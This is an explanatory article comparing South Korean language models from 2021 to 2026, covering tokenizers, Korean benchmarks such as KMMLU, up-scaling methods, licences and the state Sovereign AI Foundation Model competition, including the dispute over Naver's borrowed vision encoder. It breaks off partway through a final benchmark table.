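# EXAONE and its Korean rivals: HyperCLOVA X, Solar, A.X and Kanana compared

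## Korean language models before the state competition, 2021 to mid-2025

EXAONE is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developer, LG AI Research, is the AI institute of LG Group, a South Korean maker of appliances, batteries and chemicals. Its main Korean rivals are HyperCLOVA X, from the search and cloud company Naver; Kanana, from Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app; A.X, from the mobile operator SK Telecom; and Solar, from Upstage, a start-up whose business is selling its models.

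All five companies had models before August 2025, when the science ministry began choosing among the companies in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a competition for state computing support. Those early models are now outdated, and the scores below don't reflect what Korean models can do today.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Its size is usually given as its number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean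 and the Emergent Mirage* (2025). The total determines how much memory the machine needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computation each token requires. SOLAR 10.7B and the EXAONE models from 3.0 to 4.0 are dense, so their total and active counts are the same.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download. The licence determines whether a company may build a product on them. Apache 2.0, a standard licence, allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. Other licences let anyone download a model but prohibit commercial use.

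### Why Korean needs separate work

English made up 92.7% of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. Korean made up less than 0.02% by character count, as Kim, Kim and colleagues noted in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), the paper that introduced Naver's first HyperCLOVA. Three years later, Korean was still only 0.06% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2, or about 1.2 billion tokens out of 2 trillion. Naver, as a search company, was well placed to fill that gap. It assembled a corpus of 561 billion tokens, nearly half from blogs and most of the rest from online forums, news, reader comments and a question-and-answer site.

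The other difficulty is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Many tokenizers start from single bytes and merge the sequences that appear most often in their training text. A Korean character takes three bytes where an English letter takes one, and a tokenizer trained on little Korean learns few merges for it, so words stay in fragments. Korean also attaches particles and endings to a stem, so "school", "at school" and "from school" are different strings with a common beginning. Naver first ran a morpheme analyzer, which splits a word into stem and endings, and then had the tokenizer learn its merges within those pieces.

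Korean text takes far fewer tokens with the Korean companies' tokenizers. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) gives Naver's own count over 1,000 Korean documents, which averaged 676 tokens each with the HyperCLOVA X tokenizer, 1,420 with GPT-4's and 2,079 with the original LLaMA's. In English, HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4 were nearly equal, at 1,358 and 1,325 tokens. *EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* (An, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reports that LG's tokenizer also used fewer tokens in Korean, at 2.46 per word against 3.01 to 5.22 for the foreign models in the comparison.

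Suppose two services each charge a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, and a company feeds each of them a million Korean documents of the average length above. The bill is $676 from the service that uses 676 tokens per document and $1,420 from the one that uses 1,420. If both models have a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 32,768 tokens, the first can hold 48 of these documents at a time and the second 23. Using more tokens for the same text also slows answers, since a model writes one token at a time.

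Prices per token differ, however, and a foreign supplier that charges half as much cancels the difference. The gap in token counts is not fixed either. Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 entries against Naver's 100,000, needed only 1.51 times as many tokens as HyperCLOVA X in the same count. An efficient Korean tokenizer was an advantage in 2024, but foreign developers could copy it.

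### KMMLU, an exam written in Korea

Developers had often tested models' Korean by translating English exams, especially MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine translation leaves errors and unnatural phrasing, and that some of the questions assume knowledge of American law or slang. A model can do well on such a test while knowing very little about Korea.

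Their replacement has 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, all from Korean exams such as professional licence tests, the civil-service aptitude test and the college entrance exam. One question is about how far the outer wall of an apartment block must stand from a road under Korean housing rules, and another is about what does not count as a financial asset under Korea's accounting standards. They judged that 20.4% of a sample of 450 questions required knowledge of Korean customs, norms or law. The rest test general knowledge in natural Korean, so a model can get a good total score while doing poorly on the Korea-specific questions. Most of the licence exams require 80% to pass.

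No model came near that in 2024. The scores below come from three teams whose test settings may differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Model | Parameters | KMMLU, % | Who measured, when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | not disclosed | 59.95 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
| HyperCLOVA X, large version | not disclosed | 53.40 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
| Qwen-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 50.83 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
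| Yi-Ko-34B (Chinese Yi-34B with added Korean training) | 34 billion | 50.46 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 7.8 billion | 44.5 | An and colleagues, August 2024 |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 43.90 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 10.7 billion | 41.65 | *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, April 2024 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 40.28 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |
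| Polyglot-Ko 12.8B (Korean text only) | 12.8 billion | 29.26 | Son and colleagues, February 2024 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained only on Korean, barely beat that, while Llama 2 70B, trained on almost no Korean, scored eleven points higher than Polyglot-Ko. The benefit of more training evidently carries over from one language to another. The two Yi rows matter even more for what Korean companies did next. Further training on 40 billion tokens raised a Chinese model's score by six and a half points, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a new model, so anyone with a modest budget had a good reason to start from foreign weights.

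The argument for a home-grown model rests on the Korea-specific questions. HyperCLOVA X scored 44% in Korean history, compared with 35% for GPT-4. When Son and colleagues asked models to reason in writing before answering a subset of harder questions, HyperCLOVA X rose from 17% to 27%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo fell from 31% to 25%, with its worst losses in the humanities and social sciences. Four of the nine authors worked at Naver's cloud company, though the paper put GPT-4 well ahead overall.

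### Naver's closed models

Naver trained HyperCLOVA from scratch, and its largest version had 82 billion parameters. A first pass over 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors. Kim and colleagues at Naver tested eight sizes, so their paper is a useful record of how scale affected performance in Korean. Given 70 worked examples, the smallest version, with 137 million parameters, scored 29 out of 100 at sorting Korean news headlines by topic, and the largest scored 73. Other researchers had trained a much smaller multilingual model specifically for this task, and it scored 83.

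On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, the 82-billion-parameter model scored 32 from English into Korean but only 10 from Korean into English. The team suspected that its training corpus held too little English. HyperCLOVA X, which Naver described in April 2024, was trained on one-third Korean, one-third other languages (mostly English) and one-third program code. It came in two sizes, but Naver did not give their parameter counts.

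On HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean vocabulary, history and general knowledge, Naver measured 84.1 for the large version of HyperCLOVA X, against 60.6 for SOLAR 10.7B and 57.8 for Llama 2 70B. Its average over three broad English tests was almost exactly the same as Llama 2's. It did worse on English trivia, where Naver noted its lack of knowledge of Western culture. Naver overstated the model's Korean reasoning when it called it "unparalleled by any existing closed and open-source models". Its table of broad Korean scores omitted GPT-4, which scored more than six points higher on KMMLU, one of the tests in the table.

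Customers could use HyperCLOVA X only through Naver's chat service and paid API. Naver later released a separate line of smaller open models called SEED, which it promoted to commercial users. The *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement* has stricter terms than Apache 2.0. Anyone who redistributes a SEED model must bind the next user to Naver's list of prohibited uses, mark modified files and include an attribution notice. In June 2025 Naver added a model for step-by-step reasoning, described in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

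### SOLAR and depth up-scaling

Upstage went the other way on both counts: it started from somebody else's model and gave the result away. In December 2023 it released SOLAR 10.7B under Apache 2.0, so that any company could sell products built on it. The starting weights came from Mistral 7B, a French model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, called their method depth up-scaling. It is a form of upcycling, which means starting a larger model from the weights of a smaller one already trained, and it goes like this:

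1. Take a trained network of 32 layers, the processing stages through which every token passes in turn, and make a copy of it.
2. Remove the last 8 layers from the original, leaving layers 1 to 24, and the first 8 from the copy, leaving layers 9 to 32.
3. Join the two remainders end to end, which gives 2 × (32 − 8) = 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters.
4. Continue training on text, because the joined network at first performs worse than the one it came from.

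The second step removes layers to make the join between the two copies less abrupt. Each layer is trained to work on the output of the layer before it. Stacking two whole copies would give a larger network, but the output of layer 32, ready to be turned into a word, would feed into layer 1, which was trained on raw input. After the removals, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, a smaller jump that the team credits for the model's quick recovery in further training. The team chose 48 layers partly because of its hardware's memory limits. The result is a dense model that runs on standard software, unlike many mixture-of-experts models of the time.

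SOLAR 10.7B averaged 66.0 on six tests, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. A version tuned to follow instructions averaged 74.2, ahead of the much larger Mixtral 8x7B at 72.6. Upstage reported these figures in the paper, and all six tests are in English. The Korean scores come from Naver, a competitor, and are respectable for a model that Naver's table lists as English. Upstage's next model, Solar Pro, used the same method in 2024 to expand Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 14 billion parameters to 22 billion.

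### EXAONE opens, for research only

LG introduced its first EXAONE in December 2021 as a tool for the group. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) describes how LG developed it with Google, on Google's TPUv4 chips before they were on general sale, and opened it first to LG companies. Version 2.0 followed in July 2023. The first version that outsiders could download was the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.0, which LG trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens and published in August 2024. Among the models they compared, An and colleagues ranked it second on KMMLU and first on KoMT-Bench, a test of Korean conversation, where it scored 8.92 out of 10.

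LG's press release, *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개*, called the model "Korea's first open-source AI", although SOLAR had come out eight months earlier under a far freer licence. LG AI Research wrote in *Toward Expert AI* that it opened the model to contribute to the research ecosystem, and the licence allowed only research use.

EXAONE Deep 32B was released in 2025 under LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1*, which permitted use "solely for research purposes" and allowed competition entries only in non-commercial settings. Version 1.2, which came with EXAONE 4.0, also allowed educational use and let users redistribute modified models if their names began with "EXAONE". Selling anything still required a separate arrangement with LG. The family moved to Apache 2.0 only with K-EXAONE 2.0 in July 2026, according to LG AI Research.

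EXAONE 3.5 came in sizes of 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters and could process roughly 100 pages at once, by LG's estimate. EXAONE Deep, in the same three sizes, added training in step-by-step reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the training data as 1.6 million worked examples, 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers and 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning, and notes that LG did not release it. This training did not supply knowledge, as the 2.4-billion-parameter version later scored 60.9 on Korean school mathematics in LG's tests but 25.0 on a cleaned-up version of KMMLU, no better than guessing among four options.

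LG merged the two lines in July 2025. *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) describes models of 32 billion and 1.2 billion parameters that can either answer immediately or reason first. The larger model was pretrained on 14 trillion tokens, compared with 6.5 trillion for its predecessor. It has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and three in four of its layers attend to only the latest 4,000 or so tokens, which limits the computation needed for long texts.

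A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, training EXAONE 4.0 took about 18 times as much computation as training Naver's 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA on 300 billion tokens, though EXAONE 4.0 has well under half as many parameters. Korean developers in these years used their extra computing power more to train on additional data than to build larger models.

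By then LG had stopped using the original KMMLU, citing reports that its questions contained errors and that test material had leaked into training text. Son and colleagues had looked for such leaks in early 2024 and found no sign of them. LG switched to two tests that it publishes under its own name, described in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), so its 2025 scores cannot be compared with those in the table above.

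On KMMLU-Pro, which draws on professional licence exams, LG measured 67.7 for EXAONE 4.0 32B in reasoning mode. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 61.4 at the same size and 68.1 at 235 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion, scored 71.7. EXAONE's score is strong for a model of its size, even considering that LG chose the tests and ran most of them. LG's comparison doesn't show how EXAONE performed against its Korean rivals, because it included no other Korean company's model.

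### Kakao and SK Telecom

Kakao began releasing open models later. *Kanana*, its February 2025 report, describes a family of Korean and English models designed to use less computation, ranging from 2.1 to 32.5 billion parameters. Among other methods, Kakao applied depth up-scaling to its own weights. It first released only the smallest model.

SK Telecom followed with two model lines in the summer of 2025. By most accounts, A.X 4.0 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with much further training in Korean, the same approach that had worked for Yi-Ko, while A.X 3.1 was SK Telecom's own model, trained from scratch.

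## The first round of the state competition, August 2025 to January 2026

Korean developers had mostly kept to models of tens of billions of parameters, which *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) attributes to a shortage of AI chips and data centres. In response, the science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. LG's team promised more than 100%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

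### Rules and support

In its notice, the ministry asked for a model developed in Korea from design through pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text. It excluded models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a finished foreign model. So Upstage could not start from a foreign model, as it had with SOLAR 10.7B, which was built from a French one.

Fifteen consortia applied. On 4 August 2025 the ministry picked five, led by LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, the AI arm of the games company NCSoft. Kakao was among the unsuccessful applicants. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) puts the combined support at 200 billion won. The ministry said all five had proposed to let other companies use their models commercially.

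The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* itemizes the state support. The ministry planned to spend 10 billion won on shared data, give each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, and supply broadcast video worth 20 billion won. It offered LG, Upstage and NC AI either 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver got no processors in the first year because they had won contracts to lease them to the project. Only Upstage asked for money to recruit researchers from abroad.

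The ministry planned to drop one team every six months. Digital Today reports that the schedule was to leave four teams after January 2026, three after June and a final two in December.

### The five teams' models

The teams presented their models on 30 December 2025. The figures in the first three rows below come from the developers' reports, which are LG's report, SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The size of NC AI's model is an approximate figure from ETRI, a state research institute in its consortium.

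| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | Context window, tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 236 billion | 23 billion | 10% | 11 trillion | 256,000 | Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese, Vietnamese |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 519 billion | 33 billion | 6% | about 10 trillion | 128,000 | Korean, English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish (tokenizer) |
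| Solar Open (Upstage) | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 12% | 19.7 trillion | 131,072 | mainly Korean and English |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni (Naver) | 8 billion | – | – | – | – | – |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think (Naver) | 32 billion | – | – | – | – | – |
| VAETKI (NC AI) | about 100 billion | – | – | – | – | – |

A.X K1's weights take up more than twice as much memory as K-EXAONE's, but it needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. Naver entered far smaller models. The one it called its main entry, the 8-billion-parameter Omni, was designed from the start to handle several kinds of media. Naver presented the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model alongside Omni. NC AI originally planned a 200-billion-parameter model.

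The new models are much larger than EXAONE 4.0 but took less computation to pretrain. The usual rule of thumb, applied to active parameters, gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for K-EXAONE, the same figure LG reports. It gives about 2.0 × 10²⁴ for A.X K1, 1.4 × 10²⁴ for Solar Open and 2.7 × 10²⁴ for EXAONE 4.0, a dense model. K-EXAONE has seven times as many parameters as EXAONE 4.0 but took only a little over half the computation.

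LG also loosened its licence. The K-EXAONE terms allow commercial use, which the EXAONE licences had ruled out. Companies still need a separate agreement with LG to offer the model or a modified version to others commercially. Modified versions must have names beginning with "K-EXAONE".

### How the three surviving models work

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. K-EXAONE keeps EXAONE 4.0's mix of sliding-window and global attention layers. Its 36 sliding-window layers use only the most recent tokens, and LG cut that window from 4,096 tokens to 128. Its 12 global layers carry information from the beginning of a long document to its end, but the machine must keep a record of every earlier token for each of them.

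For a text of 262,144 tokens, 48 global layers would need about 12.6 million token records. K-EXAONE needs 12 × 262,144 + 36 × 128, or about 3.15 million, a quarter as many. With the old window it would need 3.29 million, so the narrower one saves little at that length. The change matters much more for ordinary documents, cutting the records from about 246,000 to 103,000 at 8,192 tokens.

K-EXAONE also uses multi-token prediction. During training, a small extra block learns to predict one token further ahead than the main model. In use, the block drafts a token and the main model checks it, which saves time when the draft is correct. LG reports that this makes text generation about 1.5 times as fast.

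On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, LG measured 53.5 for K-EXAONE, SK Telecom measured 36.0 for A.X K1, and Upstage measured 35.0 for its model. SK Telecom lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for A.X K1, but the long-text training it describes stopped at 32,000, which may partly explain the model's lower score.

SK Telecom's distinctive choice was Think-Fusion, a way to get one model that either reasons in writing first or answers directly, as the user prefers. EXAONE 4.0 could already do both. The difficulty is finding the right mix of training examples, which can take many expensive trials. SK Telecom instead trained two copies of the same pretrained model, one on 4.6 million examples with written reasoning and the other on 2.9 million direct answers. It then averaged their weights:

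merged weights = 0.8 × reasoning weights + 0.2 × direct-answer weights

The merged model sometimes confused the two modes, for instance by failing to mark where its reasoning ended. The team therefore trained it further on prompts that each came with both kinds of answer, then used reinforcement learning that penalised badly formatted replies. A.X K1 was still much less accurate when it answered directly. In SK Telecom's tests, it scored 80.2 on KMMLU with thinking on and 73.0 with thinking off, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 76.5 and 78.7 respectively.

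Upstage focused on getting enough training text, since Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content. It used its own Solar Pro 2 and other companies' open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens, almost a quarter of Solar Open's training text. Pretraining began with broad, noisy material, 10% of it synthetic. Upstage then raised the synthetic share in steps to 32%, 36% and 64%, and tightened its filters until only the top 35% of documents by educational quality remained. The last 1.5 trillion tokens included half a trillion tokens of hand-picked Korean text and the same amount of code.

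General Korean text came to 1.1 trillion tokens, which is under 6% of the total but roughly 900 times the amount of Korean in Llama 2's training data. One passage in Upstage's report describes all 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens as Korean, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown.

As evidence for the method, Upstage compares Solar Open with the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 23 trillion tokens. Solar Open matched it on English tests after about 11 trillion tokens, and on Korean versions of the same tests after 17.8 trillion. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic text contributed.

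### Korean scores

Each developer tested its own model in reasoning mode and chose which foreign models to compare it with. The table gives the highest score by a foreign model in each developer's comparison. Besides KMMLU-Pro, it includes CLIcK, which covers Korean language and culture; KoBALT, which tests advanced knowledge of the language; and HRM8K, which tests mathematics in Korean.

| Test | K-EXAONE | Best foreign model, LG's comparison | A.X K1 | Best foreign model, SK Telecom's comparison | Solar Open | Best foreign model, Upstage's comparison |
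|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | 67.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 72.1 | 68.1 | GLM-4.6, 71.8 | 64.0 | gpt-oss-120b, 62.6 |
| CLIcK | 83.9 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 86.3 | 84.9 | GLM-4.6, 84.9 | 78.9 | gpt-oss-120b, 77.2 |
| KoBALT | 61.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 62.7 | 48.8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, 59.7 | 44.3 | gpt-oss-120b, 52.6 |
| HRM8K | 90.9 | Qwen3-235B, 92.0 | 89.4 | DeepSeek-V3.1, 84.3 | 87.6 | gpt-oss-120b, 89.5 |

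LG and Upstage both tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, and their results for it differ by 0.2 to 2.6 points on these four tests. Gaps of that size between the Korean models therefore mean little. K-EXAONE and A.X K1 are level on three of the tests, and K-EXAONE is 13 points ahead on KoBALT. Solar Open, which has far fewer parameters, is behind both. Its best result against the foreign models was on a Korean medical exam, where Upstage measured 84.4 for Solar Open, 80.5 for GLM-4.5-Air and 75.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

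K-EXAONE did not come first on any of the five Korean tests in LG's own report. It scored no better than EXAONE 4.0 on KMMLU-Pro, but it scored 61.8 on KoBALT, up from EXAONE 4.0's 25.4.

Whether a model reaches 95% of the best depends on the test. By LG's figures, K-EXAONE scored 99% as high as DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test, but only 68% as high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, and LG acknowledged that closed models were ahead of open ones.

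### LG comes first

The ministry announced the result on 15 January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that LG scored 90.2 out of 100. The five teams averaged 79.7.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | LG | Average of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | 30.4 (by subtraction) |
| Review by 10 outside experts | 35 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
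| Trial by 49 users who work with AI | 25 | 25.0 | 20.8 |

The benchmark part had three components. LG tied with SK Telecom at 9.2 out of 10 on the NIA benchmark, the test set of Korea's National Information Society Agency. LG had the highest score, 14.4 out of 20, on 13 international tests that every team took. For the last 10 points, the ministry compared each team with a leading foreign model set as its target. LG and Upstage both got full marks, but possibly against different models.

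LG scored furthest above the average in the user trial. The 49 users, including heads of AI start-ups, tried websites built with the models and judged their usefulness and running costs.

NC AI was eliminated because of its total score. Naver was among the top four and would have advanced under the original plan to drop one team, but the ministry disqualified it because its model did not count as independently developed.

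### What counts as a Korean model

The dispute had begun on 1 January, when Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity in some of the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through a network. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its training records, and Ko apologised.

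The similarity figure was weak evidence. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers of similar size always point in roughly the same direction. For example, the invented pairs of weights (1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, 0.9, from each number turns them into (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which are exact opposites with a similarity of −1. Sionic AI conceded the problem in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, noting that such weights tend to stay positive and close together in many models, so a high score is informative only when compared with scores for other pairs of models.

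Upstage borrowed from GLM in its design. Its report says that it kept the arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. A developer who uses a published network design must still train the weights.

Critics also accused Upstage of using inference code, the software that runs a finished model, from Zhipu AI, and SK Telecom of using inference code from DeepSeek. Both companies replied that this code is separate from the model and does not affect its training. Digital Today reported that Upstage also corrected its licence attribution. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) found that LG and NC AI had faced no similar accusations.

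Naver's case was different because it had used another company's trained weights. Its 32-billion-parameter model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to turn images into signals a language model can process. An analysis put the similarity of the encoder weights at 99.5%, and Naver acknowledged the borrowing. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had built the core of the model itself. It also said it had chosen Qwen's encoder for compatibility and could replace it with its own technology.

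The rules were unclear on this point. AJP noted that the July guidelines required domestic design and pretraining but did not expressly forbid outside components, and the ministry declined to settle the matter before the evaluation. With the result, it set out three tests, which Digital Today described:

- Technically, a team may use open-source material, but it must start from freshly initialised weights and train the model itself.
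- As a matter of policy, Korea must be able to develop and run the model without outside control or licence restrictions.
- Ethically, the team must disclose its sources and comply with their licences.

The ministry said Naver failed the minimum technical condition. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said a team using an open model should have tried to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with data it had secured independently. The licence was a weaker objection because the version of Qwen that Naver used came under Apache 2.0. Only the larger 72-billion-parameter version required permission from Alibaba, and only for services with more than 100 million monthly users.

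The distinction between code and weights is sensible, because the weights contain what a model has learned, and a team that copies them has not shown that it can produce them. Naver also had some warning, since the ministry had praised all five teams in August for planning to build from scratch. But the ministry did not explain how the rule applied to a single component until it disqualified Naver, and Naver said it could replace that component.

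The rule also leaves much foreign influence unrestricted. Upstage and SK Telecom both trained on text written partly by other developers' open models, so Solar Open and A.X K1 could have picked up some of what those models had learned without anyone copying weights. The ministry's published reasons for disqualifying Naver concerned the encoder weights and did not address training on such text.

Naver accepted the decision. With three teams left instead of four, the ministry opened an extra place to the eliminated teams, the unsuccessful applicants from August and any other qualified company. Financial News (2026) reported that Naver, Kakao and NC AI all said they were not considering it. The place later went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

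## Larger models and the second round, February to August 2026

Motif Technologies won the extra place in February 2026. Its Motif 2 model, from 2025, had 12.7 billion parameters, while the three teams it joined had just presented models with 100 to 500 billion. All four teams had new models by the second evaluation in August.

### Four new models

The figures below are the developers' own, taken from the model pages of LG AI Research and SK Telecom, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and *Motif 3* (2026).

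| | K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | Motif 3 (Motif) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 750 billion | 688 billion | 250 billion | 314 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 33 billion | 15 billion | 13.2 billion |
| Starting weights | K-EXAONE, enlarged | random | 2.3% from Solar Open, the rest random | – |
| Pretraining tokens | – | 8.2 trillion | about 12 trillion | about 12.5 trillion |
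| Context window, tokens | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | – | – |

The models grew, but pretraining them did not take more computation. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations for A.X K2, 1.1 × 10²⁴ for Solar Open 2 and 1.0 × 10²⁴ for Motif 3. A.X K2 and Solar Open 2 took about a fifth to a quarter less than their predecessors. The gains therefore had to come from better data, better designs and training after pretraining.

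SK Telecom started again from random weights to train A.X K2. It filtered a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens down to 8.2 trillion, and the first and longest training stage was 72.7% English and 15.4% Korean. To reduce the computation needed for long texts, the model has a small indexer that scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones to the attention step, which is one token in 128 at the end of a full context window.

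Upstage handled long texts differently, using linear attention in three of every four layers of Solar Open 2. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every token, as ordinary attention does. Upstage says this design needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that ordinary attention in every layer would. In a small-scale trial, a 10-billion-parameter model with the new design reached a given score on MMLU, the English knowledge exam, after training on 210 billion tokens, while one with the old design needed 671 billion.

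Motif 3's attention is the most unusual of the four. Ordinary attention can spread weight over irrelevant words, so Motif computes it along two paths, "signal" and "noise", and subtracts one from the other:

output = signal − λ × noise

The model sets λ, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each token. Of the 80 attention heads (units that each compute attention separately), 64 work on the signal and 16 on the noise. In trials at about 10 billion parameters, this design reached the same training loss, or prediction error, with 9.2% fewer tokens than a standard design that also compresses the token record.

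Motif and Upstage finished their models in much the same way. Motif trained seven specialist copies, for tasks such as mathematics, software and office work, and Upstage trained twelve. At each company, a single general model then generated its own answers, and the specialist for each subject supplied the target probabilities for each token.

### What reusing weights saves and risks

LG upcycled K-EXAONE "rather than training from scratch" (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*). It increased the model's depth from 48 layers to 78, widened it, and doubled the experts per layer from 128 to 256.

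Adding depth works broadly as it did for SOLAR 10.7B, by stacking layers. Adding width is less obvious, because every layer has to accept a larger input without losing what it has learned. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes one method, HyperCloning, which replaces each block of weights W with four blocks:

| | First copy of the input | Second copy of the input |
|---|---|---|
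| First copy of the output | W/2 + η₁ | W/2 − η₁ |
| Second copy of the output | W/2 + η₂ | W/2 − η₂ |

Here η₁ and η₂ are small random numbers. For example, the old layer might multiply an input of 2 by a weight of 6 to get 12. With η₁ = 1, the new weights are 4 and 2, and the two copies of the input give 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 12. The wider model initially gives the same answers as the old one, and the random numbers let the copies become different in further training. LG's recipe may differ in detail. Earlier research that the paper cites found that stacking layers speeds up training more than widening them does.

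Upstage measured the saving directly by training two 200-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The one that inherited 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the one with random weights needed 21.5 billion, 1.7 times as many. The 8.9 billion tokens saved are less than 0.1% of Solar Open 2's pretraining. The advantage was still growing when the comparison stopped, so the total saving could be much larger, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

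Enlarging an existing model has two known risks. The first is that copied experts may stay alike, in which case the extra parameters add little. Upstage avoided this by giving all 320 of Solar Open 2's routed experts random weights. It carried over only parts whose shape had not changed, such as the token vocabulary and some attention weights. The second risk is that the enlarged model may be unstable. LG had to cap the signals in the deeper layers of its enlarged model because they grew explosively.

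An upcycled model may also keep its predecessor's weaknesses. K-EXAONE 2.0 has three times as many parameters as K-EXAONE, the model it was built from, but scored 83.5 on MMLU-Pro in LG's tests, against 83.8 for K-EXAONE. On the Korean exam KMMLU-Pro, it gained 1.8 points over K-EXAONE, while A.X K2, which SK Telecom trained from scratch, gained 11.6 over A.X K1. The two companies also used different data and later training, so upcycling may not explain the smaller gain.

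### LG gives up its own licence

The January licence in the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* restricted commercial distribution and prohibited reverse engineering and a long list of uses. If a user violated any of these prohibitions, LG could end the licence, and the user then had to destroy every copy and prove it in writing.

LG switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, which SK Telecom also chose for A.X K2, when it released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July. A company can now modify the model, rename it and sell a service built on it without asking LG. The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence. LG's instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 are written for 16 Nvidia H200 processors. SK Telecom distributes A.X K2 in a more compact number format and ran it on four of Nvidia's newer B300s.

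### The largest model scores lowest

The developers ran most of these tests themselves, in July and August 2026 or shortly before. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions, IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and τ³-Banking tests a model acting as a bank's service agent.

| Test | K-EXAONE 2.0 | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 | Motif 3 |
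|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional exams) | 69.1 | 80.5 | 78.4 | – |
| CLIcK (Korean language and culture) | 84.2 | 91.6 | 90.7 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.2 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 83.4 |
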